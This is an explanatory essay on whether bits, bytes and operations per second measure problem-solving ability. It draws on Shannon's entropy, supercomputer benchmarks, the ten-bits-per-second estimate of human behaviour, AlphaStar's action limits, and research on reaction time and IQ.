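# Do Bits, Bytes and Operations per Second Measure Problem-Solving Ability?

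## What throughput measures count and how they could bear on problem solving

A throughput measure counts the bits, bytes or arithmetic operations that a system handles per second, regardless of what the system achieves with them. Engineers use such counts to size telephone lines, disks and processors. Researchers have also estimated how many bits per second a typist or a reader processes, and how many operations per second the brain's cells perform. When a person and a machine have figures in the same unit, the figures can be compared. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have made this comparison and expected machines to reach human abilities at about the time computers matched the brain's estimated speed.

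Whether that is sound depends on how throughput relates to problem-solving ability. A pocket calculator does sums faster than any mathematician but doesn't prove theorems. Speed is hardly irrelevant, though, since nobody could run a modern language model on the calculator's chip.

### Bits, bytes and entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the American engineer Claude Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured its information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Three such choices distinguish eight possibilities and make 3 bits. A byte is eight bits, enough to pick one item out of 256. Shannon deliberately left out meaning as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because the designer of a telegraph cannot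 know in advance which message a customer will send and has to provide for all of them.

Options are often not equally likely. An outcome with probability p then carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. Entropy is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because each head carries only 0.15 bits, and tails, which carry 3.3 bits each, are rare.

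Like the lopsided coin's two sides, the letters of English are not equally likely. If they were, and no letter gave a hint of the next, each of the 26 would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.70 bits. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* calculates that the figure drops to 4.14 bits once letter frequencies are included, since E is common and Q is rare. A reader who also knows the preceding letter faces 3.56 bits of uncertainty on average, and one who knows the preceding two faces about 3.3.

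Tables of letter frequencies went no further at that point, so Shannon turned to people. In one trial, a reader guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, was told the answer after each guess, and got 89 of 129 letters right. The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible. In another trial, the reader kept guessing each letter until it was right, and 79 of 102 symbols took a single guess. The list of guess counts holds the same information as the text, since an identical twin of the reader, making the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to recover the text. A list of mostly ones has low entropy, and Shannon used counts like these to estimate the entropy of English at roughly one bit per letter when the reader knows the previous 100 letters. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon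 Game Simulation* gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

Language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word, can now take the reader's place. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran 925 stories from the forum Reddit through one. From the probabilities the model assigned to the words that actually came next, they calculated an average in line with Shannon's estimate. (Perplexity, a common score for language models, is the same average on another scale.) The one-bit figure varies with the predictor, the kind of text and the amount of preceding text available. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that for web text the bits per character keep falling slowly as the model gets more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters,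 and that poems need more bits than encyclopedia articles.

This makes a bit count an odd measure of intellectual work. By Shannon's measure, a page of random letters contains nearly five times as much information as a page of ordinary prose, even though readers learn nothing from the random letters.

An information rate is the number of bits per second left after removing predictable and irrelevant variation. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates the calculation with a typist who copies English at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. A computer that stores each character in one byte receives 80 bits per second. Treating the keystrokes as 26 equally likely letters gives 47 bits per second, and allowing for the predictability of English gives about ten. The calculation also ignores small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys, because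 force doesn't affect the copy, though it would matter a great deal to a pianist. Calculating an information rate therefore requires first deciding what the task is and what counts as doing it correctly.

### Rates, totals and capacity that goes unused

For computers, the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, especially since many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate. Training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model, is a total. A machine that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for ten days performs 8.64 × 10²³ operations, and a machine a tenth as fast performs the same number in a hundred days. If both run the same training program, the slower machine produces an equally good model 90 days later.

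Capacity is the most that a system could handle. Shannon's example was a teletype that sends one of 32 symbols at a time, so each symbol can carry 5 bits. At n symbols per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second. Shannon added that the line may carry information at a lower rate, depending on the source that feeds it. For example, a teletype that sends only the letter A conveys no information, even at full speed.

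Programs can leave most of a computer's capacity unused. FastCode (2024), an organisation that teaches programmers how to speed up their software, timed a series of programs for the same matrix multiplication, a job of about 137 billion operations. A plain Python version took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, and used 0.001% of the computer's peak speed. Rewriting it in C cut the time to 1,156 seconds. Changing the order of the loops in the C program, without altering the arithmetic, made it another six and a half times faster. After further tuning, which included spreading the work over many processor cores, the job took 0.39 seconds and used 42% of peak speed. The achieved rate rose by a factor of 53,000, while the computer's capacity and the total number of operations stayed the same.

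Even a supercomputer has several speeds, depending on how they are measured. According to TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, the Chinese machine LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations). On Linpack, the test used for the main ranking, it solved a very large set of linear equations at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its peak. On HPCG, which requires fetching data from memory much more often, as many scientific programs do, it reached 0.022 exaflop/s, or 0.8% of its peak. LineShine ranked first on both tests in June 2026 and again in November, according to Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026). An engineer could truthfully give any of these three figures as LineShine's speed, though the largest is more than 120 times the smallest.

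### Ability, and why it needs a stated set of tasks

As a working definition, problem-solving ability is how reliably a system reaches set goals across a stated range of tasks, and how hard those tasks are. Both parts are necessary because reliability alone would rank a calculator that never makes a mistake in long division above a mathematician who proves one conjecture in ten attempts, and few people would call the calculator the better problem solver.

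The range of tasks has to be explicit because rankings change with it. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the American supercomputer El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.09 times as fast on HPCG. Fugaku ranks ninth on Linpack and third on HPCG. On another test, which permits less precise arithmetic, El Capitan ranks first and LineShine fourth. Which computer is better therefore depends on the work. There is no reason to expect the comparison to be easier when one side is a person, who can probably do a wider range of things than any of these machines but is far worse at most arithmetic.

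The statement of a task should also include any time limit. A weather forecast for tomorrow is useless if it arrives next week. When the goal includes a deadline, speed is part of ability by definition, so a finding that faster systems do better partly reflects the deadline. Any reported link between throughput and ability is worth checking for this effect.

### Limit, correlate or measure

People who cite a throughput figure in an argument about ability may be making any of three claims, and they often shift between them. The first is that throughput is a limit, so a task is impossible with too little of it. The second is that throughput correlates with ability, so systems with more of it tend to do better. The third is that throughput measures ability, so the figure can stand in for ability when nobody has tested the ability itself.

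Shannon's capacity strictly limits how many bits a channel can carry per second, but how much text those bits can convey depends on how well the sender encodes it. A teletype that sends ten symbols a second cannot carry more than 50 bits per second. It can therefore send random letters, at 4.7 bits each, at about ten or eleven a second. With an ideal code that uses one bit per letter of English, the same line could carry about 50 letters a second.

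Limits on computation are mostly harder to establish, because one method may need more operations than the task requires. Suppose a computer performs a million additions per second and has to sum the whole numbers from one to a trillion. Adding them one at a time takes over eleven days. But the sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2, and someone who knows this formula can find the answer with pencil and paper in a few minutes. A claim that throughput limits some ability should therefore rest on a proof that no method can succeed with less or, failing that, an experiment in which success collapses when throughput is cut and everything else is held constant. A single system that does the task with less than the supposed minimum refutes the claim. Even if the minimum is correct, a system that exceeds it can still fail at the task completely.

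Evidence for a correlate is easier to gather. One can record the throughput and ability of each system in a sample and see whether they rise together. The result depends heavily on the sample, and a correlation that holds among existing designs can weaken once people start designing for a high score. In the early 1990s a computer's Linpack ranking was a good guide to its ranking on full-scale scientific applications, and designing for Linpack improved performance on those applications too. The link then weakened. Heroux's *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* described Linpack as "increasingly unreliable" for a growing collection of important applications and introduced HPCG, an additional test that uses kinds of computation more common in them. Data Center Knowledge's *Looking Beyond Linpack* (2013) gives the example of Titan, the top-ranked machine of November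 2012. Titan earned its Linpack score almost entirely on its graphics processors, but scientists who moved an existing program to Titan typically began by running it on the ordinary processors, which had contributed little to the score. In the same article, Jack Dongarra, one of Linpack's developers, warned that designing for a good Linpack result could now lead to the wrong choices for real work.

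Showing that throughput measures problem-solving ability requires much more, and medical researchers have thought carefully about how much. Doctors who cannot wait years to see whether a drug prevents deaths want a quicker substitute, such as a blood test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives the statistician Ross Prentice's influential definition of a good substitute. It must be associated with the outcome that matters, and it must also capture the differences that treatments make to that outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a case in which relying on association alone badly misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats were associated with cardiac death, and regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

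Baker and Kramer's *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation with the true outcome does not make a measure a reliable substitute for it. Within each of two groups of patients, the substitute and the true outcome can lie exactly on a straight line. If the two groups have different lines, the group with the better average on the substitute may still have the worse outcomes.

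The supercomputers fit this pattern fairly well, as Linpack is a good measure for comparing machines of the same design but not machines of different designs. El Capitan and the Italian machine HPC7 share a design. El Capitan is 3.2 times as fast on Linpack and 2.9 times as fast on HPCG, so the Linpack ratio predicts the HPCG ratio quite closely. The American machine Aurora and Fugaku have different designs. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but Fugaku is nearly three times as fast as Aurora on HPCG.

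For throughput to measure problem-solving ability, the equivalent of Prentice's "treatment" would be any change to a system, such as a faster chip, a better program or more training. Throughput would have to change when such a treatment alters what the system can solve, and stay the same when it does not. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's full standard very high and probably unrealistic, and it would be unfair to hold throughput to it exactly. A reasonable test is whether a rule fitted on some systems predicts the ability of others that work differently. Linpack fails this test as a predictor of HPCG, even though both measure speed and all the systems are supercomputers. Comparing a brain with a computer is harder, because their designs differ much more and the rule has to predict ability from speed.

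## Human behaviour at ten bits per second

Comparing a brain with a computer by throughput requires a figure for each. The best-known recent figure for people is ten bits per second, from a 2024 survey in the journal *Neuron* by Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. The survey collects rates from typing, reading, speech, memory contests, laboratory tests and video games.

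### Calculating a person's bit rate

The method starts from how many different things a person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. The entropy of these possible actions, H(A), depends on how finely one measures them, because a hand has many more possible positions in microns than in centimetres. Setting a task gets round this, because for a copy typist, say, only the choice of key matters. Some variation may still have nothing to do with the task, such as random slips. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract H(A|C), the entropy that remains once an observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far:

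I = H(A) − H(A|C)

For a perfect performance the second term is zero, since anyone who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke.

For the typist who copies English at 120 words a minute, the sum behind the figure of ten bits is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The low number of bits per character is appropriate because typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type at well below ten bits per second. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about four bits per second.

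Slow fingers might explain the typist's result, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task in which people take information in before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023 and spent about 5.5 of them on inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to specify one:

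65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister used results of this kind to argue that neither the fingers nor the larynx is the bottleneck. Memory doesn't seem to be the bottleneck either. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, even though the rules delay recall until five minutes after the deck first appears.

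Zheng and Meister list twelve activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Making fast, aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded speedcubing | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
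| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The rate for arm movements comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Fitts measured the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, divided it by the time people took, and found that the rate was fairly constant across conditions. Ten bits per second is a round number for the whole table, in which the highest rate is about ten times the lowest.

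### The gap between the senses and behaviour

The senses take in far more than ten bits per second. Each cone, a cell in the eye used for daylight vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable voltage levels, or nearly 7 bits, some 40 times a second. That is roughly 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, so Zheng and Meister put its capacity at 1.6 billion bits per second. The information rate of the senses is therefore roughly a hundred million times that of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

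The size of the gap depends on where one measures the input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate ten times lower, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even that is a million times the ten bits per second of behaviour. Some of the gap between a billion and ten also comes from counting the two differently. The billion is the capacity of the cones, which they would reach only if the light on each of them varied quickly and independently, whereas the ten is an information rate.

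Discarding information can also be the hard part of a task. AlexNet, a neural network that recognises images, turns a picture of 1.2 million bits into a choice among 1,000 categories, which is about 10 bits. A one- or two-line program that reports the picture's average brightness on a scale of 1,000 steps also takes in 1.2 million bits and puts out up to 10, but it can't recognise what is in the picture.

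### What the count leaves out

An information rate measures how quickly someone selects among possible outputs, regardless of how good the selection is. If a trivial page and a brilliant one are each 3,000 characters long and equally predictable from letter to letter, each contains about 3,000 bits, and a typist can copy either in five minutes. An author who thought for a year before typing the brilliant page would have a far lower rate than the typist who copied it.

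Working out a solution may add no information in Shannon's sense. The arrangement of a scrambled cube determines which sequences of turns will solve it, so a person who knows the arrangement already has all 65 bits. A memory champion who inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds and then recited its colours would score the same 11.8 bits per second as Cherry, even without knowing how to solve it.

Consistent mistakes don't lower the score either. Suppose one student gets every question in a true-or-false test right and another gets every question wrong. Both sets of answers are perfectly predictable from the questions, so both students score one bit per question. Zheng and Meister largely avoid this problem by choosing tasks that experts perform almost without error. Their rates show how fast people do things they can already do, which is of limited use when the hard part is finding a correct answer.

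### StarCraft at a human action rate

The video game StarCraft II can be used to test whether faster output makes a better player. Two opponents gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper that presented the game as a challenge for AI, reports that humans typically make 30 to 300 actions per minute, rising roughly with skill, and that professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. Zheng and Meister count each action as one bit, which they consider generous because players use the same few keys so often. Even 1,000 actions per minute, at the height of a battle, comes to 16.7 bits per second.

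In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) concluded that the program probably won through speed, which the raw averages had hidden. In one game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to Komincz's 270, and its fastest five seconds were also slower, at a rate of 495 a minute against 615. But Komincz reached his peak early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, where every command was precise. Korzekwa couldn't confidently identify any human who exceeded 400 to 450 useful combat actions a minute. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against Komincz.

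DeepMind then consulted professional players and set stricter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes them. AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one of these actions combines a selection, an order and a target, and may count as three on the game's own counter. The cap therefore corresponds to as many as 792 actions a minute on that counter. Moving the camera also counted as an action. The program had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and on average it waited another 370 milliseconds before looking again.

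Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public server in 2019 and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on which of the game's three races it played, while the humans averaged between 234 and 317. A program can evidently beat nearly all ranked players without acting more often than they do.

Comparing versions of AlphaStar is more informative still, because they all had the same cap. The version that had only learned to imitate recorded human games was rated above 84% of players. The final version then trained for 44 days against a league of other versions of the program. This training improved its play so much under the same cap that the maximum action rate can't be a measure of ability at the game. The cap does limit performance, though, since tightening it in Vinyals and colleagues' experiments made the program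 significantly worse. Loosening it also made the program worse, possibly because more of the training then went into fine control of units and less into varied strategies.

These experiments limited AlphaStar's rate of output but not how much it could compute between actions. Its actions are also not quite equivalent to a person's, because it never misses with the mouse. Wünsch, who became a co-author of the paper, found the final version's control excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve.

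Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". AlphaStar's training took a great deal of computing, but it also needed human games to learn from and a method that stopped the program from forgetting how to beat older strategies. "Simply" is therefore too strong, though the prediction may well come true.

Among people, fast play may be more a result of skill than a cause of it. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player pointed out that Komincz's idle switching shows how fast humans can press keys when they don't have to think. In a real game they are slower because they have to work out what to do, which takes a novice seconds and a professional milliseconds. If so, that would explain why action rates rise with skill among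 humans, and extra actions would help little if a player couldn't choose them well.

### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In a published Comment, as Xie and Alanwar summarise it, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help control movement unconsciously, and that this control accounts for most of the information a person handles. But Sauerbrei called the ten-bit argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

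Paradromics, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, has put a number on bodily movement. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one ten positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

The sum treats each joint as free to jump anywhere at any moment. Real joints move together, and a knee's position a tenth of a second ago largely predicts where it is now. The 465 bits therefore include much that is predictable, as do the 80 bits per second that a computer receives from the typist. Allowing for predictability reduces the typist's rate to ten. A fairer estimate would start with a task, such as staying upright on a moving boat, and count only the corrections that matter for it. Zheng and Meister did something similar with data from a tethered fly turning to follow its surroundings, and got 0.62 bits per second for that one dimension of flight. Human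 balance involves many more dimensions, and its rate could still be well above ten bits per second. Sauerbrei's objection is a good reason to apply the ten-bit figure only to deliberate choices.

A related objection is that people absorb a great deal through their eyes without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply by citing experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains learned to expect lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of the full 180, they acquired log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister also estimate that everything a person could learn in a lifetime, even at a card-memory champion's rate, would fit on a thumb drive. But the kitten calculation counts only one property of the scene, so it can't rule out that the animals learned other things.

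The higher rates in the table pose a different problem, as they may be overestimates. For reading, Zheng and Meister assume seven to nine letters per glance and a glance every 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 238 words a minute, the speed Xie and Alanwar give for a young adult reading non-fiction, the calculation used for the typist gives only about 20 bits per second. The speech rate of 39 bits per second doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites that rate for the sounds of speech and about 13 bits per second for its words. For object recognition, most participants named two drawings from a frame shown for half a second. If each name is a choice among 1,000 nouns, that makes 20 bits, or 40 bits per second, but the participants may have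 kept processing the drawings after they disappeared.

Zheng and Meister's general answer is that even a tenfold error would hardly matter beside a hundred-millionfold gap. That is reasonable when the gap is the subject, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to rank people or machines. Counting sounds instead of words can change an estimate by a factor of three or four, which may be larger than the differences of interest.

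The choice of tasks matters more for problem solving. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which a rate would be hard to define. A rate would also be hard to define for designing a bridge, because nobody can list the possible designs and give each a probability. Much of what people ordinarily call problem solving is missing from the table for this reason.

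### Musk's "bandwidth problem"

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a faster link to the brain would allow a symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They argue that a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about ten bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agreed that neural engineering may never get past this limit.

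The devices in these comparisons can't settle the dispute because they all run well below ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointed at targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers interface and at roughly 5 to 6 with a mouse. Better hardware could therefore help paralysed people a great deal before it reached any ceiling near ten bits per second.

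Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings may exist, and its size is an empirical question. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from faster interfaces. More electrodes record more signals, and a computer may decode more brain states from them, but some of those states will represent words the user considered and rejected. The user still has to choose and confirm what to say. Prediction software can speed this up by offering likely words, as long as the user can approve them. Even Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in such implants, accepts that the ten-bit result undercuts the idea that slow input and output are what hold people back.

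Sending more raw data through retinal implants has not given patients the sight they wanted. Engineers fed camera signals into the eye, where natural data rates run to gigabits per second, but according to Zheng and Meister, all the patients remain legally blind. They recommend a device that tells the user in words which people and objects are in the scene, which takes only a few bits per second.

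So few bits can be enough because the listener already knows a lot. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes only a few bytes to send, and the listener remembers that a car has wheels and an engine. The number of bits in a message therefore doesn't measure how much the speaker or the listener knows.

Their review also covers people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people are thinking. They can answer in other ways, so their overall behaviour may not have slowed as much as their speech. But anyone who judged them by the bits per second in their conversation would badly underestimate the problems they can solve.

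## Reaction times, processing speed and intelligence test scores

The figure of ten bits per second is for people in general, and doesn't show whether those who process bits faster are also better at solving problems. Psychologists have studied this for well over a century, mostly by timing people on tasks too easy to get wrong and comparing the times with intelligence test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or g, which an IQ score approximates. If people with high g simply had faster brains, a throughput measure would explain much of human problem solving.

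### Hick's law

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick timed people as they responded to one of up to ten possible signals. Reaction time rose by about the same amount each time the number of options doubled:

reaction time = a + b · log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely options, so log₂ n is the size of the choice in bits. The intercept, a, is the reaction time when there is only one option. The slope, b, is the extra time per bit, so 1/b is a rate in bits per second.

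*Clocking the mind* (Jensen, 2006) describes a console, which other researchers came to call the Jensen box, for testing the law. The participant rests a finger on a home button, hears a beep and waits a few seconds for one of the other buttons to light up. The reaction time is the time until the finger leaves the home button, and it grows with the number of buttons in use, usually one, two, four or eight. The time the hand takes to reach the lit button hardly changes, so the participant seems to finish choosing before the hand moves.

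Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, give average times from which one can work out a rough slope. Their 30-year-olds took 290 milliseconds to press a button when a zero appeared and 539 to press whichever of four buttons matched a digit. The choice among four is worth 2 bits and cost an extra 249 milliseconds:

2 bits ÷ 0.249 s ≈ 8 bits/s

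Dividing the 2 bits by the full 539 milliseconds would give only 3.7 bits per second. The slope is meant to leave out the fixed delay of seeing a signal and moving a finger, but it does so imperfectly here because the harder test also used four fingers instead of one.

### Intelligence as a bit rate

The German psychologist Erwin Roth proposed in 1964 that the slope should be related to intelligence, and Jensen built a research programme around this idea. In Jensen's theory, the rate of information processing is a component of g. A person can hold only a little in mind at once and soon loses it, so someone who processes it faster gets further with a problem before it fades. The theory predicts that the slope, which should reflect processing alone, will be a better guide to IQ than the intercept, which mostly reflects the senses and muscles.

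Siegfried Lehrl and Bernd Fischer, of what became known as the Erlangen school, went further and tried to score intelligence in bits. Ullrich, Kasten and Sabel (2005) describe the school's short test, the KAI, in *The Relationship Between Speed of Information Processing, Detection Speed and Memory Span*. The participant reads a row of 20 letters as fast as possible. The test counts the row as 100 bits and divides by the reading time, so a person who takes six seconds scores 16.7 bits per second. (Five bits per letter is slightly too high, since a random letter carries 4.7.) The participant then repeats strings of digits and letters, and the longest correct strings indicate how long information stays in memory. Weiss (1992) multiplies speed by memory span to get the capacity of short-term memory in *The relationship between short-term memory capacity and EEG power spectral density*, and calls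 that capacity rate-limiting for thought. If the person in the example retained information for five seconds, the capacity would be about 83 bits.

Researchers still use the KAI as a quick screening test. *Neural frequency-tagging of syllables in naturalistic speech is sensitive to background noise* cites a correlation of about 0.7 with full IQ, which is high for such a short test. But the KAI includes memory for digits, which standard IQ tests also include, so the correlation doesn't show what speed contributes by itself. It is also unclear whether the reading score measures a general processing rate. Ullrich and colleagues gave 107 people the KAI and a computer task that required finding an arrow on a marbled background. Faster readers found the arrow sooner, but the correlation was only −0.38. Roberts, Pallier and Stankov (1996) asked in the subtitle of *The Basic Information Processing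 (BIP) unit, mental speed and human cognitive abilities* whether the school's unit should be abandoned.

### How closely speed follows test scores

Correlations between reaction time and test scores are negative because higher scorers tend to take less time. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Schubert (2015) gives the review's average correlation as −0.24. Der and Deary report that the correlation in the review strengthened from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.40 for a choice among eight options.

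Most of those studies were small, with a median of 73 participants among the adult samples, and many used students, whose scores cover a narrow range. Both are good reasons to look at larger and more representative samples. Deary, Der and Ford did so in 2001 with 900 people aged about 56 from the Glasgow area. They found correlations of −0.31 for simple reaction time and −0.49 for a choice among four. Der and Deary's later study took in 2,196 people from the same health survey, in three age groups:

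| Age | Simple reaction (ms) | Four-choice reaction (ms) | Bits per second from the slope | Correlation with score, simple | Correlation with score, four-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 | 539 | 8.0 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 | 623 | 6.6 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 | 729 | 5.3 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Sheppard and Vernon's average correlation of −0.24 therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in test scores, and −0.49 accounts for 24%. IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone who guessed the average for every stranger would have a typical error of 15 points. Knowing each stranger's reaction time would reduce that error to 14.6 points if the correlation is −0.24, and to 13.1 if it is −0.49. If two people are picked at random and both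 measures follow a bell curve, the faster one has the higher IQ about 58% of the time at the weaker correlation and 66% at the stronger one.

The association is real and surprisingly strong for a test that consists of pressing buttons, and measurement error and narrow samples make it look weaker than it is. But the intelligence test allowed only ten minutes for 65 questions, so part of the Glasgow correlation may reflect the time limit, as Der and Deary acknowledge. Mixing ages also inflates the correlation. When they pooled their three age groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were slower and scored lower.

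### The trouble with the slope

All these correlations use average reaction times, which include the fixed delay. The slope, which is supposed to measure bits per second, correlates less strongly with IQ. In *The suppressed relationship between IQ and the reaction-time slope parameter*, Jensen (1998) conceded that the slope's correlation with IQ is typically low and often not statistically significant, and that the intercept's is usually larger. The theory predicts that the slope should have the larger correlation.

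Jensen blamed statistical artifacts and reported that the correlation rose appreciably under conditions that reduced them. His explanation has some merit, because a slope is calculated from differences between average times and so picks up the errors in all of them, and noise weakens any correlation. On the device that Der and Deary used, people's simple reaction times on two occasions correlated at only 0.67. Even so, anyone who wanted to rate a person's intelligence in bits per second would have to use that noisy slope.

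Practice could also explain what correlation there is between the slope and test scores. *Procedural effects on performance on the Hick paradigm* reports that the order of the conditions changed the slope, and attributes the slope's link with scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, to differences in how people benefit from practice. If the tests run from one button up to eight, someone who improves quickly will be at their best on the eight-button test. This flattens their slope, so fast learning could be mistaken for fast processing.

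A variant of the Jensen box, the odd-man-out task, gives another reason to doubt that bits are the right unit. Three of the eight buttons light up, and the participant has to touch the one farthest from the other two. As in the ordinary eight-button task, each press selects one of eight buttons, so it carries at most 3 bits. People take about 200 milliseconds longer, so their bit rate is lower, yet according to Jensen's book, the correlation between reaction time and IQ nearly doubles. Comparing distances evidently reveals differences between people that the number of possible responses doesn't capture.

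### Whether speed causes ability

If faster processing made people more intelligent, training that made them faster should raise their scores on other tests. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite the lack of such transfer as an important argument against speed as the cause. The argument isn't decisive, because practice may teach people a trick for one task without changing the brain's underlying speed.

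Jensen's book describes a genetic study of 2,012 related people in the Netherlands and Australia. It measured inspection time, the shortest time a figure can be shown before a second pattern covers it for a person to still judge it correctly about three times in four. Participants can take as long as they like to answer, so the speed of their hands doesn't affect the result. Inspection time correlated with IQ at about −0.40. The researchers compared a model in which perceptual speed influences IQ with one in which IQ influences perceptual speed, and neither fitted well. The best explanation was that some of the same genes affect both. On that account, speed and intelligence are correlated because both depend on how the brain develops, and speeding up perception alone would not change IQ.

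Mashburn (2023) sets out a rival explanation, executive attention, which is the ability to stay focused and avoid distraction. Someone whose mind wanders will occasionally respond very slowly, which raises their average reaction time. Rammsayer and Troche (2016) found that people's slowest responses were more closely linked to g when they had to choose between options than when there was only one. Lapses of attention could produce this pattern. Der and Deary's data offer less support. People with more variable reaction times scored lower, but almost all of that link disappeared once the analysis adjusted for their slower averages.

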